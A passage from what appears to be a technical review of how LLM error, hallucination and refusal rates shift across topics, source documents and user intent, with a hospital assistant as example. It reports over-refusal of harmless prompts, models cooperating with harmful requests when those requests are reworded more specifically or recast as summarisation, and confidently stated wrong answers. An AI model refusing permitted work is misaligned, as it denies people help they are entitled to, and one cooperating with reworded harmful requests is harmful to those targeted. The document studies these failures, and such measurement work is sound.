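Most models in these coverage studies are small or several years old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they still make more on some topics than on others. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) compared 33 models on about 250 MMLU questions in each of six domains. One domain is formal subjects, which usually means fields such as mathematics and logic. The table shows two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (since superseded) and its smaller version.

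| Domain | GPT-5.4: errors (per cent) | GPT-5.4: AUROC | GPT-5.4 mini: errors (per cent) | GPT-5.4 mini: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 4.4 | 0.640 | 6.1 | 0.723 |
| Factual | 8.4 | 0.777 | 12.0 | 0.797 |
| Social | 10.8 | 0.747 | 24.1 | 0.604 |
| Science | 11.2 | 0.649 | 18.4 | 0.725 |
| Applied | 11.6 | 0.818 | 19.8 | 0.743 |
| Formal | 16.4 | 0.539 | 27.6 | 0.572 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Both models made the most errors in formal subjects, where their AUROC was also lowest. The 95 per cent interval for GPT-5.4's AUROC in those subjects ran from 0.452 to 0.631, which includes 0.5.

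If confidence cannot separate right from wrong answers, raising the confidence cut-off for selective prediction makes the assistant answer fewer questions without lowering its error rate on those it answers. In formal subjects, GPT-5.4's error rate would then stay near 16 per cent at almost any cut-off. An operator who chose a cut-off on applied questions, where the AUROC was 0.818, would lose most of the benefit when the topic changed to formal subjects.

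The overall error rate also depends on the mix of topics. GPT-5.4's is 10.5 per cent with equal numbers of questions from the six domains, but 12.8 per cent if half the questions are from the formal domain and the rest are split equally among the other five.

GPT-5.4's error rates lie on both sides of 10 per cent, which is another reason not to extend the MMLU result for Qwen to stronger models. If most of its errors are confident, the 0.9 quantile would fall among the right answers in the humanities, where risk is low, and among the wrong answers in formal subjects, where risk is high. The threshold would then jump between topics, as it did between toxicity bands. The atlas measures errors and the ranking of confidence, so it does not test this directly, but its results suggest that a more accurate model can have a less stable threshold when its error rate is close to alpha.

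Confident errors are common in some recent models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models that answer questions as agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 per cent for nearly all its answers. In the audit's "clean" condition, 123 answers were in that range, with an average confidence of 98.5 per cent, but 82.9 per cent of them were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels and was close to calibrated in the same condition. These figures combine all subjects, but if a model states 98 per cent confidence on every subject, its overconfidence will vary with its error rate, from 3 points on a subject where it is wrong 5 per cent of the time to 18 points where it is wrong 20 per cent of the time.

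Multiple-choice tests also make models choose an option, whereas a hospital would usually prefer an assistant that can admit ignorance. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do so in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in six domains, including health and law. They gave the 36 models no documents or search tools and told them that admitting ignorance was better than answering wrongly. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including abstentions.

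At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall net score, at 4.8, and led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital that picked the overall leader would have missed the best model for health questions. The published domain chart rescales scores within each domain, so readers can use it to compare models on law but not to tell whether one model is riskier on law than on health. Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on leading models and kept a set that was hard enough, so even the unscaled scores would partly reflect that selection.

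Scores have risen sharply since launch, when the best accuracy was 39 per cent. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that removed questions most models could already answer, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 79 per cent, with a net score of 67. It therefore answers about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly and abstains or is partly right on about 9 per cent. When it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time. Two versions of Gemini 4 have hallucination rates of only 4 per cent. The next lowest rate, 8 per cent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, so a low rate does not require much knowledge.

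### Whether similar topics carry similar risk

Opoku and Banahene doubt the assumption, made in many proposals for handling topic shift, that old questions on a similar topic are a good guide to the risk of a new one. They suggest that a prompt's risk depends only weakly on its topic, and give MMLU as their clearest example. Their figures support this for the 0.9 quantile but not for the median, which was more than five times higher in the hardest category than in the easiest.

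A question's domain predicts the error rate over a large group of questions better than it predicts whether a single answer is wrong. GPT-5.4's error rate was almost four times as high in formal subjects as in the humanities, and with 250 questions in each domain, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But domain only weakly predicts whether a single answer is wrong, because most answers were right in both domains. Differences in error rate across all six domains account for only about 1.4 per cent of the variance in whether individual answers were wrong.

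To compare topic with confidence, we can use each domain's error rate as the only predictor of whether an answer is wrong. This gives an AUROC of 0.60, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer comes from a more error-prone domain than a randomly chosen right answer about 60 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The figure is slightly optimistic because we ranked the domains and tested the ranking on the same data. GPT-5.4's confidence has a higher AUROC within every domain except formal subjects, where it scores 0.539. Topic is therefore a poor way to pick out individual wrong answers, but an operator can still use it to identify groups of questions with higher error rates.

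A topic's risk also varies between models. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B made 16 errors on 250 formal questions, while GPT-5.4 made 41. On social subjects, they made 27 each. An operator who replaces a model cannot assume that the same topics will be difficult for the new one.

All of these comparisons are between broad groups, and the claim that similar topics carry similar risk requires more than a difference between groups. Questions about antibiotics should resemble questions about antivirals in their risk more than they resemble questions about contract law. Lin and colleagues state the assumption mathematically. They represent each prompt by an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and suppose that

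difference between the risk distributions at z and z′ ≤ L × distance between z and z′,

where z and z′ are the embeddings of two prompts and L is a constant. The difference on the left is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If L = 0.5 and two prompts are 0.2 apart, the chance that the risk score exceeds 0.9, for example, can differ by at most 10 points between them.

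The assumption is plausible when similarly worded questions require similar knowledge. It is less plausible for pairs such as "What is the usual adult dose of this drug?" and "What is the adult dose of this drug in severe kidney failure?", which share a topic and most of their words but may differ greatly in difficulty. L would have to be large to accommodate such pairs, and the bound would then allow almost any difference. Neither study estimates L. Lin and colleagues' weighting method, which builds on this idea, improves coverage, but it also keeps more answer options, which raises coverage on its own. The improvement therefore does not by itself show that similar topics have similar risk.

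The hospital can test a threshold more directly by labelling a random sample of questions from the new topic. With 200 labels, it could distinguish a violation rate of 20 per cent from one of 10 per cent, but not 12 per cent from 10 per cent.

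## Changes in source domain: summarisation

In a source-domain shift, the instruction stays the same but the documents come from a different kind of source. A hospital might test its assistant on summarising short discharge letters, then ask it to summarise nursing notes, insurance rulings or an infusion pump manual. Rewording a harmful request as a summarising task is a different kind of change, because it alters what the user seems to want.

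A new source usually differs in length, vocabulary, density of facts and layout, and each difference can make unsupported statements more common. In a long document, the model has to combine facts that are far apart. It may pair a drug from page two with a dose from page nine, and so recommend a treatment that appears nowhere in the document. Models also tend to lose information from the middle of long inputs, as *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) discusses. When the vocabulary is unfamiliar, the model may expand an abbreviation wrongly. A laboratory report with forty values gives it more chances to copy the wrong one than a letter with two. A number in a table gets its meaning from its row and column headings, and the model can lose that link when software turns the table into lines of text.

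Two passages published by Vectara, which sells tools for detecting unsupported statements, show how much documents can differ. One is from a news article in which the writer describes having panic attacks. The other, from an electronic device's manual, explains which numbered pins control which start-up settings. A loosely worded summary of the article can still be true, but a summary of the manual is false if it swaps two pin numbers.

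### Vectara's old and new leaderboards

Since 2023, Vectara has ranked language models by how often their summaries contain "hallucinations", meaning statements that the source article does not support. A model summarises each article, and a detector called HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) scores the summary from 0 to 1, where 1 means fully supported. One minus this score is a predicted risk score. Vectara counts a summary as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that are hallucinated. AA-Omniscience also reports a hallucination rate, but that rate concerns wrong answers to factual questions.

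By late 2025 the best models had bunched together at the top, so Vectara replaced the articles. The old set had about 1,000. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, give its median length as about 217 words. The new set has 7,731, which run from 50 to 24,000 words according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a summary of the project. Several other things changed at the same time:

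| | Old leaderboard | New leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | mainly news, with some Wikipedia | ten categories, including law, medicine and finance |
| Difficulty | not graded | about half "low complexity", half "high complexity" |
| Prompt | asks for a concise summary based only on the passage | also forbids inference, limits length to 20 per cent of the original and lets the model decline |
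| Detector | HHEM-2.1 | HHEM-2.3 |

The old rates below come from Vectara's page of 12 August 2025, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard*. The new rates come from Vectara's announcement, which gives exact figures for only a few models.

| Model | Old rate (per cent) | New rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4 | above 10 |
| Grok 4 | 4.8 | above 10 |
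| GPT-5 | 1.4 with high reasoning effort, 4.9 with minimal | above 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3 for the original, 7.7 for a later version | above 10 |

The increases varied widely between models. Flash-Lite's rate hardly changed, while gpt-oss-120b's more than quadrupled, which reversed their order. GPT-5's rate at least doubled, whichever setting Vectara used the second time. The announcement doesn't specify the version of DeepSeek-R1, so the published figures don't show whether its rate rose or fell.

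Press coverage had treated the old rates as properties of the models. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* was based on rates of 1.4 per cent for GPT-5 and 1.49 per cent for GPT-4o, a difference of about one summary in a thousand. An operator choosing a model for long legal documents would have learned little from it.

### What else could have raised the rates

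The new rates don't isolate the effect of law, medicine and finance, because the articles also became longer and harder, and Vectara changed both the instruction and the detector.

Longer articles raise the rate partly because Vectara counts summaries rather than statements, and longer articles allow longer summaries. The new length limit allows a 2,000-word summary of a 10,000-word article, but only about 43 words for the median article in the old set. If every statement independently had a 1 per cent chance of being unsupported, a summary of five statements would have a 4.9 per cent chance of containing at least one error, and a summary of twenty would have an 18.2 per cent chance. This arithmetic exaggerates the effect, because HHEM scores the summary as a whole and one small error may not push the score below 0.5. Even so, a shift to longer articles can raise the rate per summary without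 raising the rate per statement.

The new prompt should, if anything, have lowered the rate, because it instructs models not to infer or use their own knowledge. It also includes a sentence for models to use when they decline an article, and Vectara excludes declined articles from the rate. A model that declines the hardest articles will therefore look more faithful than one that attempts them all. Vectara reduced this problem by limiting its main chart to models that summarised at least 95 per cent of the articles.

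The change of detector could have had a large effect. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares HHEM-2.3 with HHEM-2.1-Open, a free version of the older detector, on news summaries from RAGTruth, a dataset with human labels. At every document length, recall, the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector flags, was at least 0.758 for HHEM-2.3 and at most 0.377 for HHEM-2.1-Open. If 5 per cent of summaries were hallucinated and neither detector raised false alarms, switching from HHEM-2.1-Open to HHEM-2.3 would raise the reported rate from at most 1.9 per cent to at least 3.8 per cent on the same summaries.

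It is unclear whether the old leaderboard used that free version. Vectara's page names the commercial HHEM-2.1, while Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, name HHEM-2.1-Open. If the leaderboard used the commercial version, which may have had better recall, the change of detector may have mattered less.

The increases are too uneven to be explained by a detector that caught a larger share of every model's errors, which would multiply all the rates by the same factor. Flash-Lite's rate rose by about a seventh, while that of gpt-oss-120b more than quadrupled. False alarms common to all models cannot explain the rates above 10 per cent either, because they would also count towards Flash-Lite's total, which is only 3.3 per cent. So either the models' error rates really diverged on the new articles, or HHEM-2.3 is sensitive to something in the way some of them write. The published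 rates are not enough to determine which.

Vectara has a commercial interest in the result. Its announcement ends by offering HHEM and a "hallucination corrector" to readers who want fewer hallucinations, and high hallucination rates make both products more attractive. The company also chose the articles, wrote the prompt, built the detector and keeps the articles private. Keeping them private helps prevent developers from training models on the test, but it also means that outsiders cannot relabel the summaries. The figures could still be accurate, but these are reasons to want human labels before treating them as rates of real errors.

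### Separating domain from length

Comparisons within the new set are more informative than comparisons between the two sets because they keep the prompt and the detector version fixed. Vectara reports that rates are higher for high-complexity articles than for low-complexity ones, generally rise with length across ten length groups, and differ consistently, on average, between categories.

These patterns may still reflect a single underlying effect. Suppose models hallucinate on 4 per cent of short articles and 12 per cent of long ones, whatever the subject. If half of the medical articles are long but only a tenth of the business articles are, the rates will be 8 per cent for medicine and 4.8 per cent for business. An analyst comparing the two categories would find a domain effect that doesn't exist. Comparing medical and business articles of the same length would avoid this error, and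 with 7,731 articles Vectara has enough data to publish that comparison.

As with question topics, the overall rate depends on the mix of texts that the test's designers choose. FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024) tests whether models keep to the documents they receive. Its texts are up to 32,000 tokens long, the same maximum as Vectara's, and 29.0 per cent of them are medical and 22.3 per cent legal. A hospital that summarises only clinical notes needs the score for medical texts, which neither test's overall score provides.

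Other work holds the domain fixed and varies document length. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* divides scientific documents into three equal groups by length and compares human summaries with the average for language models. People's lead in faithfulness grew from 0.26 points on the shortest documents to 0.57 on the longest, and in informativeness from 0.18 to 0.54. Length therefore affects how models compare with human writers even within a single domain. The wider gap does not show how much of the change came from models doing worse and how much from people doing better.

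The effect is not a simple decline, though. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) examines short summaries of Wikipedia texts by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and divides each summary into five consecutive parts. A higher score means a more faithful part:

| Length of the text | Opening part | Final part | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
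| 4K | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 8K | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

On average, summaries of the longest texts were as faithful as those of the shortest, and summaries of medium-length texts were more faithful than both. But the final part of the summary was much less faithful for the longest texts. If the hospital's summaries end with the discharge medication, an average over the whole summary would hide this drop in the part that matters most.

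Isolating the effect of domain requires documents of equal length from several domains, with people labelling the summaries. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) has much of this design. Its English data consist of 25 documents from each of six domains, summarised by eight systems, for a total of 1,200 summaries. Three annotators checked each summary sentence for factual errors. Equal numbers of documents do not guarantee equal lengths, so isolating the effect of domain also requires matching or adjusting for length.

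Even with perfect matching, 25 documents per domain would reveal only large differences. Suppose one summary in five contains an error. If the 200 summaries in a domain were independent, the standard error of that domain's error rate would be 2.8 points. But eight summaries of the same confusing document are likely to fail together. If all eight summaries of each document always succeeded or failed together, the effective sample size would be 25 and the standard error would be 8 points. The standard error of the difference between two domains therefore lies between 4 and 11 points. The same number of labels would give a more precise estimate if they covered more documents, with fewer summaries of each.

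There is fairly good evidence that length and difficulty affect risk, but weaker evidence that law or medicine is riskier than news at the same length, since that evidence comes mostly from category averages from one company's detector.

### Detectors shift as well

A detector also learned from particular documents, and its accuracy can change when the documents do.

Vectara's own tests show that a hallucination detector's accuracy can depend on the length of the source text. On summaries of meetings, HHEM-2.3 flagged 58.6 per cent of hallucinated summaries (its recall) when the source text was below 4,608 characters and 73.2 per cent when it was longer. If 10 per cent of summaries were hallucinated in both groups, the detector would correctly flag 5.9 per cent of the summaries of shorter texts and 7.3 per cent of the others, so the longer texts would look riskier. Vectara also reports balanced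 accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a detector flags and the share of faithful summaries it passes, so guessing gives 50 per cent. On summaries of media interviews, the balanced accuracy of HHEM-2.3 hardly changed with length, while that of HHEM-2.1-Open fell from 71.6 to 62.6 per cent.

Huang and Lane (2026) tested detectors more widely in *SHAM-Bench*, which combines 6,461 examples from six datasets in a single format. In all six, people had marked the unsupported words. Three of the datasets include summaries. The share of unsupported words was 3.0 per cent in RAGTruth's summaries, 15.4 per cent in FaithBench, and 46.6 per cent in a set that Zhou and colleagues labelled in 2021, which contains very short summaries from models older than today's chatbots.

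The table gives F1 scores for three detectors. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines recall with precision, the share of flagged words that are unsupported.

| Detector | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench | Zhou summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on RAGTruth, where hallucinations are rare | 0.835 | 0.323 | 0.357 |
| Trained on PsiloQA, where 96 per cent of examples contain hallucinations | 0.053 | 0.225 | 0.547 |
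| GPT-5-mini, following a written instruction | 0.541 | 0.387 | 0.514 |

Huang and Lane also compared how much text the trained detectors flagged with how much people had marked. The RAGTruth detector flagged little text in all three summary sets, in line with the low rate in its training data, so it under-predicted hallucinations in the other two. The PsiloQA detector over-predicted them on question-answering sets where they were rare. Both detectors had learned the hallucination rate in their training data and applied it to other datasets.

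The F1 scores exaggerate the difference in skill. SHAM-Bench averages F1 over examples, and its results imply that an example with no unsupported words scores 1 if the detector flags nothing and 0 if it flags anything. A detector that never flagged a word would therefore score 1 on every clean summary. It would average only about 0.09 on the Zhou set, where 91 per cent of the summaries contain hallucinations. Part of the RAGTruth detector's 0.835 on its home data, where hallucinations were few, therefore comes from flagging nothing in clean summaries.

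The datasets also differ in which teams marked the errors, what rules they followed, and which models wrote the summaries. SHAM-Bench is good evidence that a detector's error rates do not carry over from one collection to another, but it does not isolate source domain as the cause.

One of its results does concern layout. AlignScore, a detector that judges whole sentences, did badly on descriptions written from structured records, where only about a quarter of the sentences it flagged were actually unsupported. Huang and Lane suggest that its training data contained no such records. If a hospital switched from summarising letters to summarising database entries, the share of sentences flagged could jump for this reason alone.

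GPT-5-mini's performance varied less across the benchmark's six tasks than that of any trained detector, but on RAGTruth's summaries it performed much worse than the detector trained for them. A hospital with many labelled discharge letters might do best to train its own detector for those letters and use an instructed model for everything else.

### How far detectors agree with people

FaithBench (Bao et al., 2025) was an early attempt to compare hallucination detectors with human annotators on the output of modern models. It contains 75 articles from Vectara's old leaderboard, each summarised by ten models, and its annotators sorted the problems by kind. An "unwanted" hallucination contradicts the article or adds something unsupported. A "benign" one is true but absent from the article, such as a remark that insulin treats diabetes. Readers might disagree about whether a "questionable"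 case is a hallucination.

Tamber and colleagues tested detectors on FaithBench and three other sets, leaving out the benign and questionable cases. When HHEM-2.1-Open judged whole summaries, its balanced accuracy was 76.6 per cent on summaries by older models, 69.4 per cent on summaries of meetings, 64.4 per cent on RAGTruth's summaries and 52.6 per cent on FaithBench, barely better than guessing. The best existing method reached 68.8 per cent on FaithBench. The FaithBench scores understate how well detectors do on ordinary documents, because Bao and colleagues deliberately picked articles on which detectors, including HHEM-2.1-Open, disagreed.

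Tamber and colleagues then raised the best figure to 84.0 per cent with FaithJudge. It gives a language model the article, the summary to judge, and other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors. The FaithBench test supplied nine such summaries for each one assessed. This method works well for ranking new models on a fixed set of articles, but it doesn't help with a new ward's notes until somebody has labelled summaries of those notes.

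Even 84 per cent is not accurate enough to read the hallucination rate directly from the flags. FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations, or 81.3 per cent, and 27 of 203 faithful ones, or 13.3 per cent. If *p* is the true share of hallucinated summaries, the share it flags is

0.813 × *p* + 0.133 × (1 − *p*).

It would flag 16.7 per cent of summaries with *p* at 5 per cent and 20.1 per cent with *p* at 10 per cent, so a doubling of the true rate would look like a small rise. Its false-alarm rate is probably lower on ordinary articles than on FaithBench's difficult ones, but false alarms can easily outnumber hallucinations whenever hallucinations are rare.

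We can solve the formula for *p* and so correct the flagged share:

*p* = (flagged share − 0.133) / (0.813 − 0.133).

This correction is sound under label shift, which leaves the detector's two error rates unchanged, but a new source domain may change them. For example, if the true rate stays at 5 per cent but unfamiliar abbreviations push the false-alarm rate up to 20 per cent, the detector flags 23.1 per cent of the summaries, and the correction turns this into an estimate of 14.4 per cent. The hospital would wrongly conclude that its summariser had become almost three times worse.

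### A worse summariser or a worse detector?

To answer this question, the hospital needs people to check some of the summaries that the detector flagged and some that it passed, in both the calibration and deployment settings. Running more summaries through the detector cannot replace these checks. Checking only the flagged summaries would reveal false alarms but not missed hallucinations.

Suppose that the detector flags 4 per cent of the summaries of discharge letters and 12 per cent of the summaries of a new ward's notes. In each setting, reviewers label 100 flagged summaries and 200 others, drawn at random within each group:

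| | Discharge letters | New ward's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share that the detector flags | 4 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Flagged summaries that reviewers find hallucinated | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Other summaries that reviewers find hallucinated | 4 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Estimated true rate | 5.1 per cent | 6.6 per cent |

The estimate for the new notes is 0.12 × 0.40 + 0.88 × 0.02, or 6.6 per cent. The flagged share rose by 8 points, but the estimated true rate rose by 1.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about −1.4 to 4.2. Most of the apparent deterioration therefore came from the detector, whose flags were correct 80 per cent of the time on letters and 40 per cent on the new notes. If reviewers had confirmed 80 of the 100 flags on the new notes, the estimated true rate would have been 11.4 per cent, and the summariser itself would have been worse.

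Six hundred labels are enough to rule out a true rise of 8 points here, but not one of 3 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the summaries that the detector passed, because there are many of them and each mistake found in the labelled sample represents many others. Any extra labels should therefore go to these summaries. Labelling 800 of them in each setting instead of 200 would reduce the margin of error from 2.8 points to 1.7.

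All of this assumes that the reviewers are right. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the view that human evaluations of long-form summaries are not reproducible, and notes that long texts are harder to check and allow many valid summaries. Huang and Lane found that an instructed detector missed about a quarter of the passages that people had marked. GPT-5.4 attributed 64 per cent of those misses to human labelling errors, but nobody verified its judgements.

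The definition of an error matters as much. By the majority labels that Tamber and colleagues used, 53 per cent of FaithBench's summaries contain unwanted hallucinations, but the figure rises to 73 per cent if benign and questionable cases also count. The hospital should decide beforehand whether a true but unsupported remark is an error, and have two reviewers label each summary without seeing the detector's verdict. The same reviewers should label both letters and ward notes, shuffled together. If surgeons label the letters and nurses label the notes, a difference in how strict they are will look like a difference between the documents, and a larger sample won't correct this.

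## Changes in user intent: answering and refusing

User intent, meaning what the user wants the output for, is a hidden variable that the system has to infer. The hospital's assistant receives only the words of a request, so reviewers cannot check the request against its purpose the way they can check a summary against its source document.

Researchers use "intent" in three ways. In work on safety, it usually means the purpose behind a request, such as treating a patient or poisoning one. In work on dialogue systems, it means the task category, such as renewing a prescription. It can also mean the system's prediction of either. Below, "user intent" means the purpose and "inferred intent" means the prediction. A system can identify the task category correctly without identifying the purpose. For example, "What is the largest safe dose of this painkiller?" is a question about doses whether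 the user wants to treat someone or poison them.

### When different people send the same words

Suppose only staff can use the assistant, and 1 per cent of all requests have a harmful purpose. The painkiller question arrives 1,000 times a month, and two of the senders want to hurt somebody. The hospital then opens the assistant to the public. Harmful requests still make up 1 per cent of the total, but more of them now take the form of this question, so 20 of its 1,000 senders want to hurt somebody. The same text now carries ten times the risk, which is concept shift for any model that receives only the text.

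Such a change can reverse the right decision. Suppose that answering a sender with a harmful purpose costs 100 times as much as refusing a harmless one. If *p* is the share of senders with a harmful purpose, refusing is cheaper on average when

100 × *p* > 1 − *p*,

which means when *p* is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. The assistant should answer when *p* is 0.2 per cent and refuse when it is 2 per cent. If the hospital had calibrated its filter on staff requests, the filter would go on letting the question through.

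### Misreading what the user wants

An assistant can misread a request, or it can read the request correctly and still respond badly. Misreading is easier to measure for task categories than for purposes, because people can label the categories. In *Risk-Calibrated Intent Routing for Conversational AI via Signed Lexical Evidence*, Cheng, Yang and Lin (2026) studied a system that predicts a request's category and then either acts on the prediction or asks a follow-up question. They used labelled requests to set a confidence threshold that should keep the error rate at or below 5 per cent among the requests the system acts on. Over ten runs on CLINC150, a dataset with 150 categories, the system acted on an average of 99.7 per cent of the test requests and misread 4.9 per cent of those.

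They then added requests that fitted none of the categories, until these made up 10 per cent of the total, and counted each one the system accepted as an error. The error rate rose to 14.1 per cent, which implies that the system accepted about 96 per cent of the unsupported requests. The supported requests were so easy that the threshold could meet its target while rejecting almost nothing, and the calibration data contained no unsupported requests to show that a stricter threshold was needed. Cheng and colleagues recommend calibrating on representative requests and handling unsupported ones separately, but they did not test whether a recalibrated system would still answer enough requests to be useful.

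Typing mistakes also caused misreadings. Swapping two neighbouring letters in one word of each request raised the error rate on CLINC150 to 19.4 per cent, although the users' aims had not changed.

### Recognising a purpose and responding differently

To isolate the other failure, researchers have to check that the model understood the request. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, built this check into RiskCueBench, a benchmark released in October 2026. It contains 120 harmful purposes, 15 in each of eight categories such as sabotage, identity deception and access to restricted data. Each purpose has an abstract version and a more specific one, and each of these is written with and without an explicit warning of risk. All four versions keep the same action, object and goal, and none contains usable instructions.

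Each of 25 models received every prompt twice. In one pass, the model had to state the action, object, goal, context and requested format. Its answer was scored from 0 to 4, where 3 meant that it had recovered the main intent. In the other pass, it responded as an ordinary assistant. The main analysis compares a model's responses to the abstract and specific versions of a prompt only if the model recovered the main intent from both.

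| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Change in refusal rate | Change in unsafe cooperation | Change in safety score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 3,000 | −16.4 points | +10.2 points | −0.42 |
| Main intent recovered from both versions | 2,335 | −17.5 points | +10.7 points | −0.44 |
| Full intent recovered from both versions | 766 | −6.4 points | +3.7 points | −0.22 |

In the main analysis, refusals fell and unsafe cooperation rose between the abstract version and the specific one. Unsafe cooperation means a response that moves the user towards the harmful goal. The 95 per cent interval was about 7 to 31 points for the fall in refusals and 2 to 24 points for the rise in unsafe cooperation, though the rise was borderline after a correction for multiple tests. Explicit warnings had no clear effect in the same kind of comparison.

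Removing the misread pairs made the fall in refusals slightly larger. It should have made the fall smaller if misreading had been the cause. In the 665 pairs that the check removed, refusals fell by only 12.6 points.

The last row of the table fits this interpretation less well. Among pairs where the models recovered the full intent, the effects were about a third to a half as large, and none was conclusive after correction. Partial misunderstanding may therefore explain some of the main result. Alternatively, the 766 pairs may over-represent models or purposes with small effects. Effects varied widely between model families and were close to zero in several.

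The check also shows only that a model can state the intent when asked, not that it inferred the intent while writing its response. For an operator the failure is the same either way, but the remedy may differ, because a model that did not infer the intent might improve if it had to state it before answering.

Two features of the benchmark make the size of the effect uncertain. First, Wang and colleagues kept the prompts abstract so that they could publish them safely, and their sample prompts ask the model to judge whether a request is risky. Answering such a question is not obviously harmful, so fewer refusals do not necessarily mean less safety. Second, language models produced the labels. On 400 records chosen to include many borderline cases, the labels matched a human consensus 77 per cent of the time for refusals and for unsafe cooperation, but only 40 per cent for the safety score.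 The fall in refusals is therefore better supported than the fall in the safety score.

### Moving harmful inputs to another task or setting

In one experiment from *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, published in May 2026, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues took the harmful inputs from four safety benchmarks and told five models to summarise each input's core intent without carrying it out. The table gives the lowest and highest harm rates among the five models.

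| Benchmark | What counts as harmful | Original task (per cent) | Summarising (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotAnswer | failing to refuse | 2.4 to 25.1 | 22.6 to 62.5 |
| ToxiGen, hateful statements | toxic text | 0 to 1.5 | 2.4 to 34.3 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxic prompts | toxic text | 0.5 to 5.9 | 3.6 to 24.4 |
| HarmBench | carrying out the harmful request | 3.5 to 89.0 | 2.0 to 29.5 |

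Much of the shift under summarisation, which Gugg and colleagues find alarming, is what we would expect from a model that followed the instruction. A faithful summary of a hateful statement repeats the hateful idea, and a summary of a dangerous request is not a refusal, so both raise the measured harm rate. Neither summary carries out a dangerous request, which would explain why the HarmBench rate fell. The user's purpose may also have changed, since a hospital moderator could need such a summary to deal with a complaint. The experiment shows that we cannot use a harm rate measured on one task in place of the rate on another, but it is weaker evidence that the models became more dangerous.

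In the other experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the inputs to fit finance, social media, sports and chemical engineering while keeping their intent. Claude 3 Haiku compared each rewritten harmful input with the original and scored it on criteria including fit with the new setting, preservation of intent and overall quality. Average quality ranged from 3.54 to 4.54 out of 5, depending on the benchmark and the setting. With an average near 3.5, many rewrites may have lost part of their intent, and the validation relied on a language model's judgement.

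On HarmBench, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harm rate fell from 39.0 per cent to 7.5 per cent in finance but rose to 50.0 per cent in sports. For the toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, measured toxicity fell in all four settings. Gugg and colleagues suspect that the classifiers miss harm in specialised vocabulary. The rewritten prompts may also have been milder, or the models may have handled them better. Deciding between these explanations would require human labels.

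The classifiers agreed too little to resolve the question. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was above 0.2 in only two of 24 comparisons. Low agreement is unsurprising when one classifier detects refusals and another detects toxic language. The five models, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, are also several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

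### Refusing harmless requests

The opposite error is to refuse a harmless request, such as the nurse's question about overdoses. XSTest, published in 2023, drew attention to this error with prompts that use alarming words in innocent senses, such as "killing" a computer program.

Most current models now pass that test, but they still make mistakes on newer tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models in August 2026 on prompts from several public benchmarks. OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, while StrongREJECT contains harmful prompts. A reply counted as a refusal only if two other models both labelled it as one.

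| Model | XSTest: refused (per cent) | OR-Bench-Hard: refused (per cent) | FalseReject: refused (per cent) | StrongREJECT (harmful): refused (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5 mini (August 2025 version) | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 97.4 |
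| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 94.9 |

These figures cover only refusals the model itself wrote. For Opus 5, a separate screening system blocked another 17.4 per cent of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts and 16.3 per cent of the StrongREJECT prompts. Together, the model and the screening system refused or blocked 23.6 per cent of the harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts, nearly four times the rate in the table.

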